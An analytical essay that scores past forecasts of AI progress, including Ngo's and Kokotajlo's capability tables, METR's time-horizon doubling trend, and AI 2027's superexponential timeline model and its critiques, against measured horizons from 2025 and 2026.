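Ngo's claim that one-hour AGI was a couple of years off was the most accurate on the software measure. The 50% horizon reached one hour between February and April 2025, depending on the suite, two years after he made the claim. The 80% horizon reached one hour about a year later.

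### The same claims on the standard of general ability

Scoring these claims as worded would require an agreed sample of intellectual tasks, with experts timed on each. One commenter suggested having a language model draw up the sample. But according to *What is the t-AGI framework?* on AISafety.info, a reference site written by specialists and volunteers, there is no consensus on which tasks to include. Even without an agreed sample, finding enough short tasks that AI fails would refute an entry in the table.

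AI still failed at some short tasks in 2025. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI described some of them that May in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025), which tried to explain why AI had automated so little short work. OSWorld is a benchmark of simple computer tasks that take people a median of 112 seconds. People scored about 73%, and the best AI system scored a little over 40%, which falls well short of doing pretty much all intellectual tasks of that length. Kokotajlo's entry of 100 seconds for 2025 was therefore probably too high that spring, even though o3's software horizon was 73 times longer. AI may have reached 100 seconds later that year, since Ho expected OSWorld scores above 85% by the end of it. Ngo's entry of 25 seconds is harder to test because few benchmarks consist of tasks that short.

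Kokotajlo's 2026 entry, 2,000 seconds (about half an hour), is also doubtful. In November 2026 Newsroom America reported that METR had asked models to score philosophical arguments, and that they did worse than people. METR also had models design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Designing an evaluation takes a person much longer than half an hour, but scoring an argument may not. One weak area doesn't refute "pretty much all", but there are probably others. METR expects time horizons across economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so whether a system meets a standard like Kokotajlo's depends on its weakest areas.

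There is better support for the consequence Kokotajlo expected from the 2026 entry, that AI would by then be doing much of AI research and noticeably speeding it up. Newsroom America also describes a heavily redacted METR study from the same month, according to which AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Kokotajlo had said he would watch for this sign. If the estimate is right, the speedup came when he predicted, and possibly before AI could do all half-hour tasks. The estimate also fits the finding of Kinniment and colleagues that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly. His entry for 2027 can't be scored yet.

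Ngo's one-hour claim can't be resolved as worded, though it was probably too early. AISafety.info puts the systems of spring 2025 at one minute and "close to" one hour, but cites no test results. It infers from METR's seven-month doubling time that one-hour AGI is a few years off. One minute to one hour is almost six doublings, so at that pace one-hour AGI would arrive in late 2028. Ngo's examples of one-hour work include online errands, which systems that failed most of OSWorld's two-minute tasks would have done poorly. But the definition requires only most tasks, so a system could be bad at using a computer and still qualify.

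### The ten-minute claim and its market

Soon after Ngo's prediction, a user opened a market on the ten-minute claim on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions. The market, *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, attracted about 100 traders and resolved NO on 17 January 2026.

The market's creator would judge the claim by asking people for counterexamples and deciding which were credible. Any Manifold user counted as a typical white-collar worker unless the task needed a skill that fewer than about one in ten users would have. The creator promised to allow 48 hours of discussion before resolving the market, and did not bet on it. Only publicly available models were likely to count, so the market could resolve NO even if a private model had fulfilled Ngo's forecast.

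Under these rules, a single credible task was enough for the market to resolve NO. The market's page doesn't name a decisive one, but commenters easily proposed candidates. One trader had just spent five or ten minutes adding an auto-save to some column filters at work, which required knowing the company's code. He asked whether that would count and was told it would. Scheduling a meeting with three people by email would also count, as would finding datasets on mortality by age in Cambodia. Making a video call to the boss while pretending to be in the office would not count, because it means faking a human identity.

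The auto-save example matters because METR's tasks exclude this kind of work, while the market allowed ten-minute jobs that were quick only for someone who already knew the project. Ho also gives the example of email, where models write reasonable messages faster than anyone but often lack the earlier conversations and the sender's preferences that a good reply depends on.

Reliability was the other obstacle. One trader pointed out that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 completed about half of a set of 4-to-15-minute tasks in METR's August 2024 tests. The trader argued that 15% was a better estimate than the market price of 37%, because METR's result was an average and the market was about the worst case. Another trader countered that limiting the market to common skills removed many of the hardest tasks. In January 2025 the price on Manifold was 25%, so traders already thought the claim would probably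 fail.

By METR's measure, models had passed ten minutes well before the deadline. tdo noted in August 2025 that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 for the best earlier models. For GPT-5.2, released that December, a logistic curve through its 50% and 80% horizons gives a success rate of about 93% on ten-minute software tasks. This figure is rough because METR's curve fits short tasks poorly, but a model that fails about 7% of tasks in its best field is far from beating any human on any task.

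A second Manifold market on the same claim gave examples such as email, Excel and Word, and its traders disagreed about the word "typical". One complained that the word made it hard to know what was allowed, because a typical worker can hardly sum a column in Excel. Another replied that it only limits which tasks count, and that the AI has to beat every human at the chosen task, including people who are very good at Excel. On that reading, the claim was harder to satisfy than the first market's title suggests, and NO was an even safer bet.

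So the claim failed as worded, though a version about average success on software tasks would have come true. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such forecasts, found that the forecasts it checked about 2025 had mostly overestimated progress, though people who make bold near-term predictions are more likely to be optimists. Ngo gave the ten-minute claim only a better than even chance, so one failure is weak evidence about his judgement.

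### Apps, papers and plans that take days

Several other items on Ngo's list involve work that takes people a day or more. He gave developing an app and reviewing a scientific paper as examples of one-day tasks, yet he expected AI to do both by the end of 2025, when he expected it to be just reaching ten minutes on computer tasks in general. Evidently he thought AI would be able to do some one-day tasks years before others.

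Ngo predicted that AI would autonomously design, code and distribute whole apps, though not the most complex ones. Manifold's *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps* set a stricter test. AI had to write at least 99% of the code, people could do no more than a tenth of the other work, and the app had to attract 100,000 real users, 10,000 paying a dollar each, or 1,000 paying ten dollars each. In early November 2025, traders gave this a 29% chance. Ngo hadn't mentioned the number of users, which depends on marketing and luck as well as on the AI.

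His prediction, as worded, was probably right about designing and coding. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post about software engineering (SWE), describes AI systems completing very large projects with only moderately sophisticated supporting software. A simple app is a smaller job than these projects. Two models from the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, had already done significantly better than the post's author expected. Whether AI could also distribute an app without help is less clear, because that involves accounts, payments and app stores. The prediction as a whole therefore remains undecided.

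Ngo predicted that AI would do better than most peer reviewers. The Manifold market *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025* was to resolve on Ngo's judgment in January 2026. He would compare AI with the median reviewer at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, on which reviews people prefer when they don't know who wrote them and which reviews catch more important errors. If the two comparisons gave different answers, the market would resolve at 50%. The market stood at 73% in August 2025.

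Traders disagreed about how hard it would be to beat the median reviewer. The market's creator looked through reviews of rejected ICLR papers from 2024 and estimated that over 10% made no substantial comment on the content, so the median might be easy to beat. Another trader argued that reviewers are most valuable in the few cases where a well-written paper has a serious technical flaw. An AI could write better reviews of ordinary papers and still miss those flaws, just as an airport scanner that always reports "no bomb" is nearly always right but misses every bomb. A 2024 preprint had already reported that people preferred AI reviews, but it didn't test whether AI caught more errors. The evidence in the market therefore supported Ngo's forecast on preference but left open whether AI caught more errors.

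Ngo also listed things that the best humans would still do better at the end of 2025, and one was robustly pursuing a plan over several days. This was correct, even for software. The longest measured 50% horizon that December was under one working day, and the 80% horizon was under an hour. (Writing down a plan was a separate item. Ngo expected AI to beat any human at that across a wide range of fields, and thought it wouldn't achieve much, because the best plans are often to try something, see what happens and adjust.)

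Humans didn't keep their lead in software for long. By April 2026 the 50% horizon was at least two working days, and Redwood Research was describing even larger projects where the results were easy to check. People may well still be ahead on work that is hard to check or that has to succeed nearly every time. In 2023 Kokotajlo replied to this part of the list that AI would be able to do nearly everything on it by the end of 2027, with manual labour perhaps taking a year or two longer. Ngo predicted 2029 or 2030 for plans lasting several days. Kokotajlo's date is already the better one for software.

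Ngo also gave scientific breakthroughs, such as finding new theorems, as an example of one-month work. He expected people to still be better at these at the end of 2025, though he thought AI would have proved at least one new theorem. That was right at the time. In the summer of 2025, AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but failed to solve its hardest problem. A year later, several had perfect scores, and *Hurtling through 2026* reports that within a couple of months AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified.

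After METR published an evaluation of AI research skills, a reader asked Ngo in the comments to revisit his 2023 predictions, and the thread shows no reply. According to another comment there, Kokotajlo's forecast was holding up pretty well because horizons had kept growing, plausibly superexponentially. That is a fair judgement of the growth rate on software tasks, but it doesn't establish that AI could do pretty much all intellectual tasks of the lengths in his table.

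## Forecasts that extended the measured trend at a steady rate

In 2023, Ngo and Kokotajlo had to guess both how capable AI systems were and how fast they would improve. From March 2025, forecasters could take both numbers from METR's data. The simplest method was to assume that the horizon would keep doubling at the same rate, and several people published such forecasts over the following year. Nearly all of these forecasts have turned out too slow for software tasks.

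### The case for a steady exponential

The strongest argument for extending the line is that the trend had already held through big changes in how developers built models. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon grew from a few seconds to about an hour, as the leading systems went from raw text predictors like GPT-3 to chat models like GPT-4 and then to reasoning models like o1. Forecasters could extend the line without foreseeing any of these changes, which they would have had to do if they had based their forecasts on what drives progress.

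An exponential curve also fitted the data well, accounting for at least 96% of the variation in the horizons of METR's 11 frontier models. A straight-line increase in hours fitted poorly, and so did a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a finite date. METR considered more flexible curves, such as a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows, but thought 11 points were too few for them. A double exponential includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it would always fit at least as well, whether or not growth was really speeding up. The good fit therefore favoured a steady exponential over a straight line, but was only weak evidence that the doubling time was constant.

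METR also partly tested the trend on data outside the fit. It first measured models from 2023 onwards, without using its very short tasks, and found a doubling time of 191 days. It later measured GPT-2 and GPT-3 with a new set of tasks lasting seconds, and their horizons were close to what it got by extending the earlier trend line backwards.

Another worry was that the trend might hold only for clean tasks. METR scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a limited resource or an environment that changes by itself. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but on tasks of under an hour their success rate rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half. Even the messier half was fairly clean, since no task scored above 8 out of 16, and METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

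In the week METR published, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that the trend would more likely than not last until at least 2028, because spending on computing power and algorithmic research, the main causes of AI progress, was set to keep rising until then. He also expected growth to slow after about 2030 if AI had not transformed the economy by then, because companies couldn't keep increasing their spending at the same rate.

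The main rival forecast was a plateau. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes a preprint by University of Pennsylvania researchers who argued that the apparent exponential was an S-curve about to flatten. An S-curve looks exponential in its early part, so the early data can't rule one out. METR points out that the early data can't show when a plateau would come either, because small differences in the early points give very different ceilings. So far the plateau has not appeared on software tasks. Todd worried more specifically that reinforcement learning might work well on one-hour tasks but stop working on longer ones, where it is harder to tell the model whether it succeeded. Newsroom America reports a similar limit for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Todd's worry may therefore still prove right outside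 software.

### METR's forecast of March 2025

METR asked when a model would reach a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) on software tasks. It chose a month partly because of Ngo's examples of one-month work, such as founding a startup, and partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month.

METR's paper estimated that the horizon doubled every 212 days, or seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. A revised version of the paper gives 207 days. METR illustrated the calculation with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024. Reaching 167 hours would take eight doublings. At 218 days each, a slightly different estimate of the doubling time, that would take 4.8 years, until autumn 2029.

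To get a range, METR repeated the extrapolation 10,000 times for each source of error, randomly varying the tasks, the test runs, the models included, the human completion times and some settings of the analysis. With all of these combined, the central date was late 2029 and the 80% interval ran from late 2028 to early 2031. METR also repeated this using only the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025, which put half of the probability in 2027 and early 2028. METR had much less confidence in this second version because it used only six models.

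The one-month date depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. METR calculated that the date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half the measured one, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long. METR could therefore say that even if the measured horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend implied that within a decade agents would do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

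METR warned that its interval covered only uncertainty about the past trend. Most of its uncertainty about the future came from whether the trend applied to real work and whether the growth rate would change. It discussed three things that could change the rate. It thought limits on computing power would slow growth somewhat, training models to act as agents would more likely speed it up, and AI would start to automate AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. On balance, METR's reasoning implied an earlier date than its central estimate.

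### Checking the rate against the models of 2026

METR's one-month forecast isn't due until late 2028 at the earliest, but its growth rate can be checked now. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had when it made the forecast, came out in February 2025 with a horizon of about 56 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026, a little over 13 months later. By then, the horizon would have grown to about 3.5 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 9.5 hours if it doubled every four. METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which includes the four-month figure but not the seven-month one.

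Doubling every seven months gives a horizon far below the one measured for Mythos Preview. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 94 minutes, the top of its interval, seven-month doublings would still give only 5.9 hours. The fastest rate in METR's interval, a doubling every 171 days, gives 4.9 hours from the original starting point. Combining the higher starting point with the faster rate gives about 8.2 hours, still just short of the lower bound for Mythos Preview. The 30% correction for noise in the task lengths that METR (2026) tried in March would lower that bound to about 6 hours, which is still too high for the seven-month rate.

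Seven-month doublings also gave too low a forecast for the model before Mythos Preview, so the error was not limited to Mythos Preview, which might have been an unusually large jump. They would have produced a horizon of about 3 hours by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, but the low end of that model's measured interval is 5.3 hours.

The four-month doubling time gives a forecast of 9.5 hours, which is within the interval but near the bottom. In March 2025, METR already had evidence for a rate at least that fast. The models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, which would have meant about 14 hours by April 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of real software issues, the doubling time was only about 70 days. METR had good reason to distrust the 70-day figure, because the benchmark's time estimates were too low for its easiest tasks. Four issues that annotators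 had labelled as taking under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the easiest tasks makes weak models look weaker than they are, which makes progress look faster.

The problem with the 104-day figure was instead that it came from very few models. METR thought no forecast from such a short period would be robust, so it built the very short tasks to extend its data back to 2019. The longer record gave a more precise doubling time. But it also gave models from 2019 to 2022 as much influence on the forecast as the newest ones, which made the estimate less accurate if the rate had already changed.

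Growth after early 2025 was faster than the long-run rate, although there was a reason to expect it to slow. The best models of 2023 and 2024 were passing through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian later identified as easy. By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range.

The one-month forecast has not resolved yet, but it now looks too late. If the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and returns to doubling every seven months, it would reach one month in spring 2028. Starting from the lower bound of 8.5 hours, it would reach one month around October 2028, at the very start of METR's range.

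Results from TH2 suggest an earlier date. According to The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A working week is 40 hours, so a working month is two doublings away, and at that rate a model would reach it by about mid-2027. The doubling time would have to lengthen to 11 months or more for the milestone to fall within METR's main range. The version of the forecast that used only the 2024–2025 trend is on course. However, a week on TH2 may not be comparable with the hours on the older suites.

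### Todd's weeks and Schrittwieser's working days

Todd used the seven-month doubling trend to forecast that by late 2028 AI would complete half of the tasks that take people several weeks, and two years later half of those that take several months. The arithmetic is right, since doubling every seven months from one hour in February 2025 gives about 86 hours, or two working weeks, in November 2028, and more than five working months two years later.

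Neither forecast has reached its target date, but progress on software tasks is ahead of both. Todd's trend line puts a 40-hour horizon in spring 2028. If The Information's report on GPT-6 Astra is right, that horizon arrived more than a year early.

METR's data gave less support to Todd's forecast that AI would also do multi-day tasks with close to 100% reliability by late 2028. At the ratio between 50% and 80% horizons in the 2025 data, a model with a 50% horizon of 86 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 17 hours, or two working days. Its horizon at close to 100% reliability would be much shorter. This part of the forecast therefore depended on either faster growth or a large gain in reliability.

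In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, forecast that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. GPT-5 had the longest measured horizon at the time, 2 hours 17 minutes. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, the long-run trend, it would reach eight hours in late August 2026, so Schrittwieser expected slightly faster growth than the trend.

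The forecast came true early when measured at a 50% success rate on METR's tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It failed at an 80% success rate, because the best measured horizon by mid-2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes. The 80% threshold is arguably fairer, since "able to work for a full day" sounds closer to 80% than to 50%.

The forecast was even less accurate for ordinary office or research work. Months after Schrittwieser's deadline, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two top models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

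In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections of METR's horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at four months per doubling. The real delay could be longer, because Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR projection did. Naam based the projections on general benchmark scores instead of METR's tests of the same models, so projection error could explain part of the gap.

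Another forecast of the working-day milestone used a growth rate closer to the long-run rate. After GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out in November 2025, a commenter on the forum LessWrong extended the trend since o3 and predicted an eight-hour horizon in September 2026. The first measured model to reach eight hours came out seven months before that date.

### Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile about 15 and the 80th about 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at just under five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 because the recent rate might be faster than the long-run rate.

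By 5 March Cotra thought the forecast much too low and guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours. The reason was Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra looked at its results on individual tasks rather than the uncertain 12-hour estimate. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to be longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 of them reliably. With ten months left, Cotra no longer found it plausible that the best agents in December would fail half of all 24-hour tasks.

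Cotra also pointed to projects outside the suite, in which AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game to a new platform. Each would take a person weeks or months. The instructions were extremely precise, and Cotra thought the horizon for such work was already above 100 hours. Cotra's guess of over 100 hours by December was for tasks like METR's, which have looser instructions.

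The median forecast from January was almost certainly too low. The forecast was for whatever METR had reported by 31 December, using its task set at the time, so results from TH2 count. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, it is well above the median and at the 80th percentile. Faisal doesn't say which success rate "a work week" refers to, but METR's headline measure is the 50% horizon.

March's guess is still unresolved. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the reported pace of 3.6 months per doubling. A newer model could still reach 100 hours, but METR would also have to measure it by the end of the month. Capabilities are improving but also "getting harder to measure", as Kinniment and colleagues put it in the title of their November update.

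Cotra also doubted that the measure would mean much at that length. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide between several people, but a month-long software project divides fairly well, and a project that takes years is nearly always a collection of smaller ones. If long projects always divided cleanly, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could manage projects of any size, with some agents planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra thought they probably don't, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might be a two-month task. A METR colleague suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. If long projects do divide well, extending the trend at a steady rate in hours of one person's work will give dates that are too late for the longest projects.

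### Predictions made just before a measurement

Some people predicted METR's result for a model that had already been released. They didn't have to guess how capable the next model would be, so their errors show how hard the measurement itself is to predict.

In February 2026 a forecaster asked Twitter followers what METR would find for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Their average answers were 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, so the poll was a third too low. Its figure for GPT-5.3-Codex was no more than 6.5 hours, so the poll was at least a third too high. The respondents ranked the two models in the wrong order, but their average for the pair, 8.3 hours, was close to the measured average of about 9. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 includes 7.9 hours, so the measurement doesn't rule out that estimate.

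The forecaster who ran the poll also estimated horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. The first estimate for Opus 4.6 was far above the poll's, largely because of one very high score on a reasoning benchmark. The forecaster suspected that the companies had published only their best results, and so settled on 8.7 hours. Two weeks later the same method, updated with new data, gave 11 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while METR measured about six.

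Estimates for Claude Mythos Preview varied even more. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared the benchmark scores of 19 models with their METR horizons. On the 14 reasoning models the two matched very closely, and the fitted line gave 16 hours for Mythos. Donahue published this on 7 April, a month before METR reported "at least 16 hours". METR couldn't measure above 16 hours, so the true horizon may be well above Donahue's estimate. A LessWrong post used the jump in Epoch's capability index to estimate 87 hours, which is above the top of METR's interval.

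### Whether the misses share a direction

These forecasts cover different dates and durations, so they are easiest to compare as doubling times. The table gives a doubling time for each forecast, starting from the best model that had been measured when the forecast was made. For Greenblatt's fast scenario, the starting point is Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Forecast | Doubling time it required | Result on METR's software tasks |
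|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 7 months | Growth so far faster; due late 2028 to early 2031 |
| Todd, March 2025 | 7 months | Growth so far faster; due late 2028 |
| Schrittwieser, September 2025 | 6 months | True and early at 50%; false at 80% |
| LessWrong comment, late 2025 | 7 months | Seven months too late |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 5.7 months | Median very probably too low; due 31 December 2026 |
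| Cotra, March 2026 | 3.5 months or less | Open |
| Greenblatt's fast scenario for 2025 | 2 months | Did not happen |

The measured doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview was 3.3 months if Mythos Preview's horizon was exactly 16 hours, and it ranges from 2.3 to 4.2 months across the whole interval for that horizon. Every forecast that assumed a doubling time of six or seven months was too slow at the 50% success rate, as was Cotra's January median.

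These five failures came from one shared assumption, that the average rate since 2019 was the best guide to the next year or two. Todd took the trend line directly from METR, and Cotra started from the same long-run trend. The failures are therefore much weaker evidence of a general tendency to underestimate AI than five independent errors would be.

Other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's measured horizon that month was 2 hours 17 minutes, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without very large jumps. In December 2024, Cotra forecast scores on several benchmarks for the end of 2025, and nearly all were too high. Cotra's 2026 forecasts were too low. By August 2026, Cotra judged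 that AI was reaching milestones in games, logistics, video and mathematics 30 to 50% faster than predicted in January.

Forecasts that extended METR's long-run trend in 2025 and early 2026 erred in the same direction when measured at 50% success on software tasks. This pattern doesn't hold for benchmark forecasts in general, and Schrittwieser's forecast was too optimistic at an 80% success rate.

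### Whether the ranges were too narrow

METR's range for the doubling time, 171 to 249 days, was too narrow as a forecast. On TH1.1, METR's interval for models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which doesn't overlap with the earlier range. METR had never offered that earlier range as a forecast of future growth, and said that real forecasts would have larger errors. But its headline date came with a range of 2028 to 2031, which a reader could easily take for the full uncertainty.

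Extending the trend since 2024 instead of the full trend since 2019 moved the middle of the forecast from late 2029 to around the end of 2027. This shift of roughly two years was about the width of the whole 80% interval. METR published both versions, so a forecaster could have given each some weight and arrived at a range from 2027 to 2031.

Cotra's range covered a wider span of growth rates. Its ends, 15 and 40 hours, correspond to doubling times of about eight months and 4.3 months (131 days). METR published the same 131-day doubling time two weeks later for models since 2023, so reaching the top of Cotra's range required only that the average pace of the previous three years continue. METR's rate for models since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, leads to about 110 hours by the end of December, close to Cotra's revised guess. Cotra had left a 20% chance of a result above 40 hours, so an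 outcome near 40 hours wouldn't show that the range was badly calibrated. A final figure above 100 hours would be stronger evidence that it was too narrow.

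## AI 2027 and the forecasts that the trend would speed up

Some forecasters assumed from the start that the growth rate would rise. In April 2025, a month after METR published its trend, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, released *AI 2027*. The scenario describes how AI systems might automate coding, then AI research, and then reach superintelligence during 2027. Its dates came partly from a model of time horizons. The model included acceleration for the same two reasons Kokotajlo had expected it in 2023: skill at short tasks would carry over to long ones, and AI would speed up AI research.

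### How the model turned horizons into dates

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading AI company would first have a "superhuman coder" internally. This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers.

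Lifland and Jurkovic started from the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had put at 15 minutes. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figure of seven months for the trend since 2019 and about 3.5 months for the trend since 2024. Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, 45% that it would be exponential, and 10% that it would slow down. Jurkovic's figures were 40%, 50% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

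Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed most about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Lifland thought about six months would be enough on real work, but he put the equivalent horizon on METR's tasks at ten years because he thought they were much easier than real work. His 80% range was one month to 1,200 years.

The table shows how long the horizon takes to grow from 15 minutes in March 2025 to each of these lengths. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours, as they did.

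| Growth | To 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | To 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling every 4.5 months | 45 months (December 2028) | 73 months (April 2031) |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months (August 2027) | 37 months (April 2028) |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times longer than Jurkovic's. This delays the superhuman coder by more than two years if the doubling time stays constant, but by only eight months if each doubling is shorter than the last. The shrinking doublings take 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, after passing one working year around the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* estimated that METR's seven-month doubling would bring year-long horizons only around 2035.

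The full simulation then added time, typically four months, for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, subtracted about a month because companies have better models than they release, and accounted for AI speeding up research in the meantime. Both forecasters got a median of 2027, with 80% ranges of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

A second method began with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that METR also uses. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best people on it, then added the time needed to close the gaps between those problems and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without supplied tests. The largest gap was again time horizon. Lifland estimated that, at the 2024 pace of progress, AI would need 18 months to reach 80% success on month-long tasks.

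After considering factors outside both methods, Lifland gave a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, and Jurkovic gave 2028. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave a combined median of 2033. The year in the scenario's title was roughly its authors' single most likely year, but they put most of the probability on later years. The scenario should therefore be scored as a fast but plausible path, and the medians as the forecasters' central estimates.

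### The reasons for expecting faster doublings

Little data supported a speed-up in April 2025, because METR's faster doubling time since 2024 came from only a few models. METR suggested that training models to act as agents had caused the speed-up, but warned that this training might bring only a one-time gain.

The main argument was that people manage long projects with general skills. According to the AI Futures Project, someone who builds a company over twenty years plans, remembers, organizes and learns, and so breaks the project into much shorter stages, without needing a special twenty-year skill. An AI that acquired these skills could apply them to projects of any length. Going from one-second to one-day tasks should therefore require more new skills than going from one-year to 100,000-year tasks, although the two increases are similar in proportion. Lifland and Jurkovic made the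 same argument about shorter tasks, but were unsure that it applied to AI, because models had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

Redwood Research later gave a more specific version of the argument for software that is easy to check. An agent that keeps noticing its mistakes and recovering from them can continue indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling should be easier than the last. Redwood judged that AI was already well past that point on such tasks. The argument is weaker for work where the agent can't tell that it has made a mistake.

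AI 2027 also argued, more abstractly, that if AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, the horizon must reach infinity on some finite date. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog disagreed, because a system only has to exceed what one person could do in a lifetime. A steady exponential would eventually reach that level too. The objection is sound, so superhuman ability by itself doesn't imply superexponential growth. Support for superexponential growth has to come from the argument about general skills or from the data.

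METR's method also doesn't provide a usable human horizon for comparison. People in its experiments often gave up on long tasks, so their own horizon was only about an hour by the formal definition. The AI Futures Project reasonably took this as a sign that people won't spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay. Without a usable human horizon, the forecasters had to guess which horizon corresponds to a superhuman coder.

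### titotal's criticism and the authors' reply

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* went through the assumptions and the simulation code, which was only about 300 lines long. Much of the article was about the superexponential curve, for which titotal found little justification. Lifland checked the article for errors before it came out.

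Oddly, the starting horizon hardly affects the date the curve predicts. One reader showed this by comparing starting horizons from 15 milliseconds to four hours. With Lifland's ten-year requirement and a first doubling of 4.5 months, an AI that starts at 15 minutes meets the requirement in 37 months. One that starts at 15 milliseconds, a horizon 60,000 times shorter, takes only about six and a half months longer. In this case, very different measurements give almost the same date, even though measured progress is supposed to be the model's main evidence.

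One of the model's authors conceded that this behaviour was probably wrong. He explained that they would have thought rapid acceleration much less likely if AI had been at a lower horizon, so they had in effect tuned the assumption to the horizon at the time. He also admitted that the simulation handled superexponential growth crudely. His reply answers the 15-millisecond example, but it also means that the assumption that each doubling would take less time than the last was a judgment about 2025 rather than a pattern found in earlier data.

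More broadly, Lifland argued that a flawed model is still worth publishing because readers can see where the forecast comes from, as titotal had done, and others can improve it. He still thought there was a substantial chance of superexponential growth, but agreed that anyone who ruled it out should think a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much less likely.

Lifland had already changed the model in response to feedback. His May 2025 version moved the median from 2027 to 2029 with the first method and from 2028 to 2030 with the second. According to titotal, the changes fixed some of the problems but left most in place.

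In December 2025, AI 2027 also reported a bug in its model. The speedup from AI was meant to increase gradually from its current value to the value for a superhuman coder. If the speedup starts at 1.1 times and ends at 8.5 times, the intended formula gives 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. AI 2027 estimated that this shifted the model's median by about nine months.

That month the group released its new AI Futures Model, which still depended heavily on the disputed assumption that successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. When a reader removed that assumption, the model's forecast date for automated coding moved to 2042.

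### The mistaken graph

The AI Futures Project had also shared a graph that showed the 80% horizon rising steeply, and readers could compare each new METR result with it. But the curve contained an error, and neither it nor the intended curve was an actual trajectory of the model.

The error in the published curve changes the forecast's score. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared METR's 80% horizons with both the published curve and a corrected one. The corrected curve was a central trajectory among those from the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed. Horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the corrected curve, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published one. At 0.66 times the forecast pace, progress expected to take ten months takes about fifteen.

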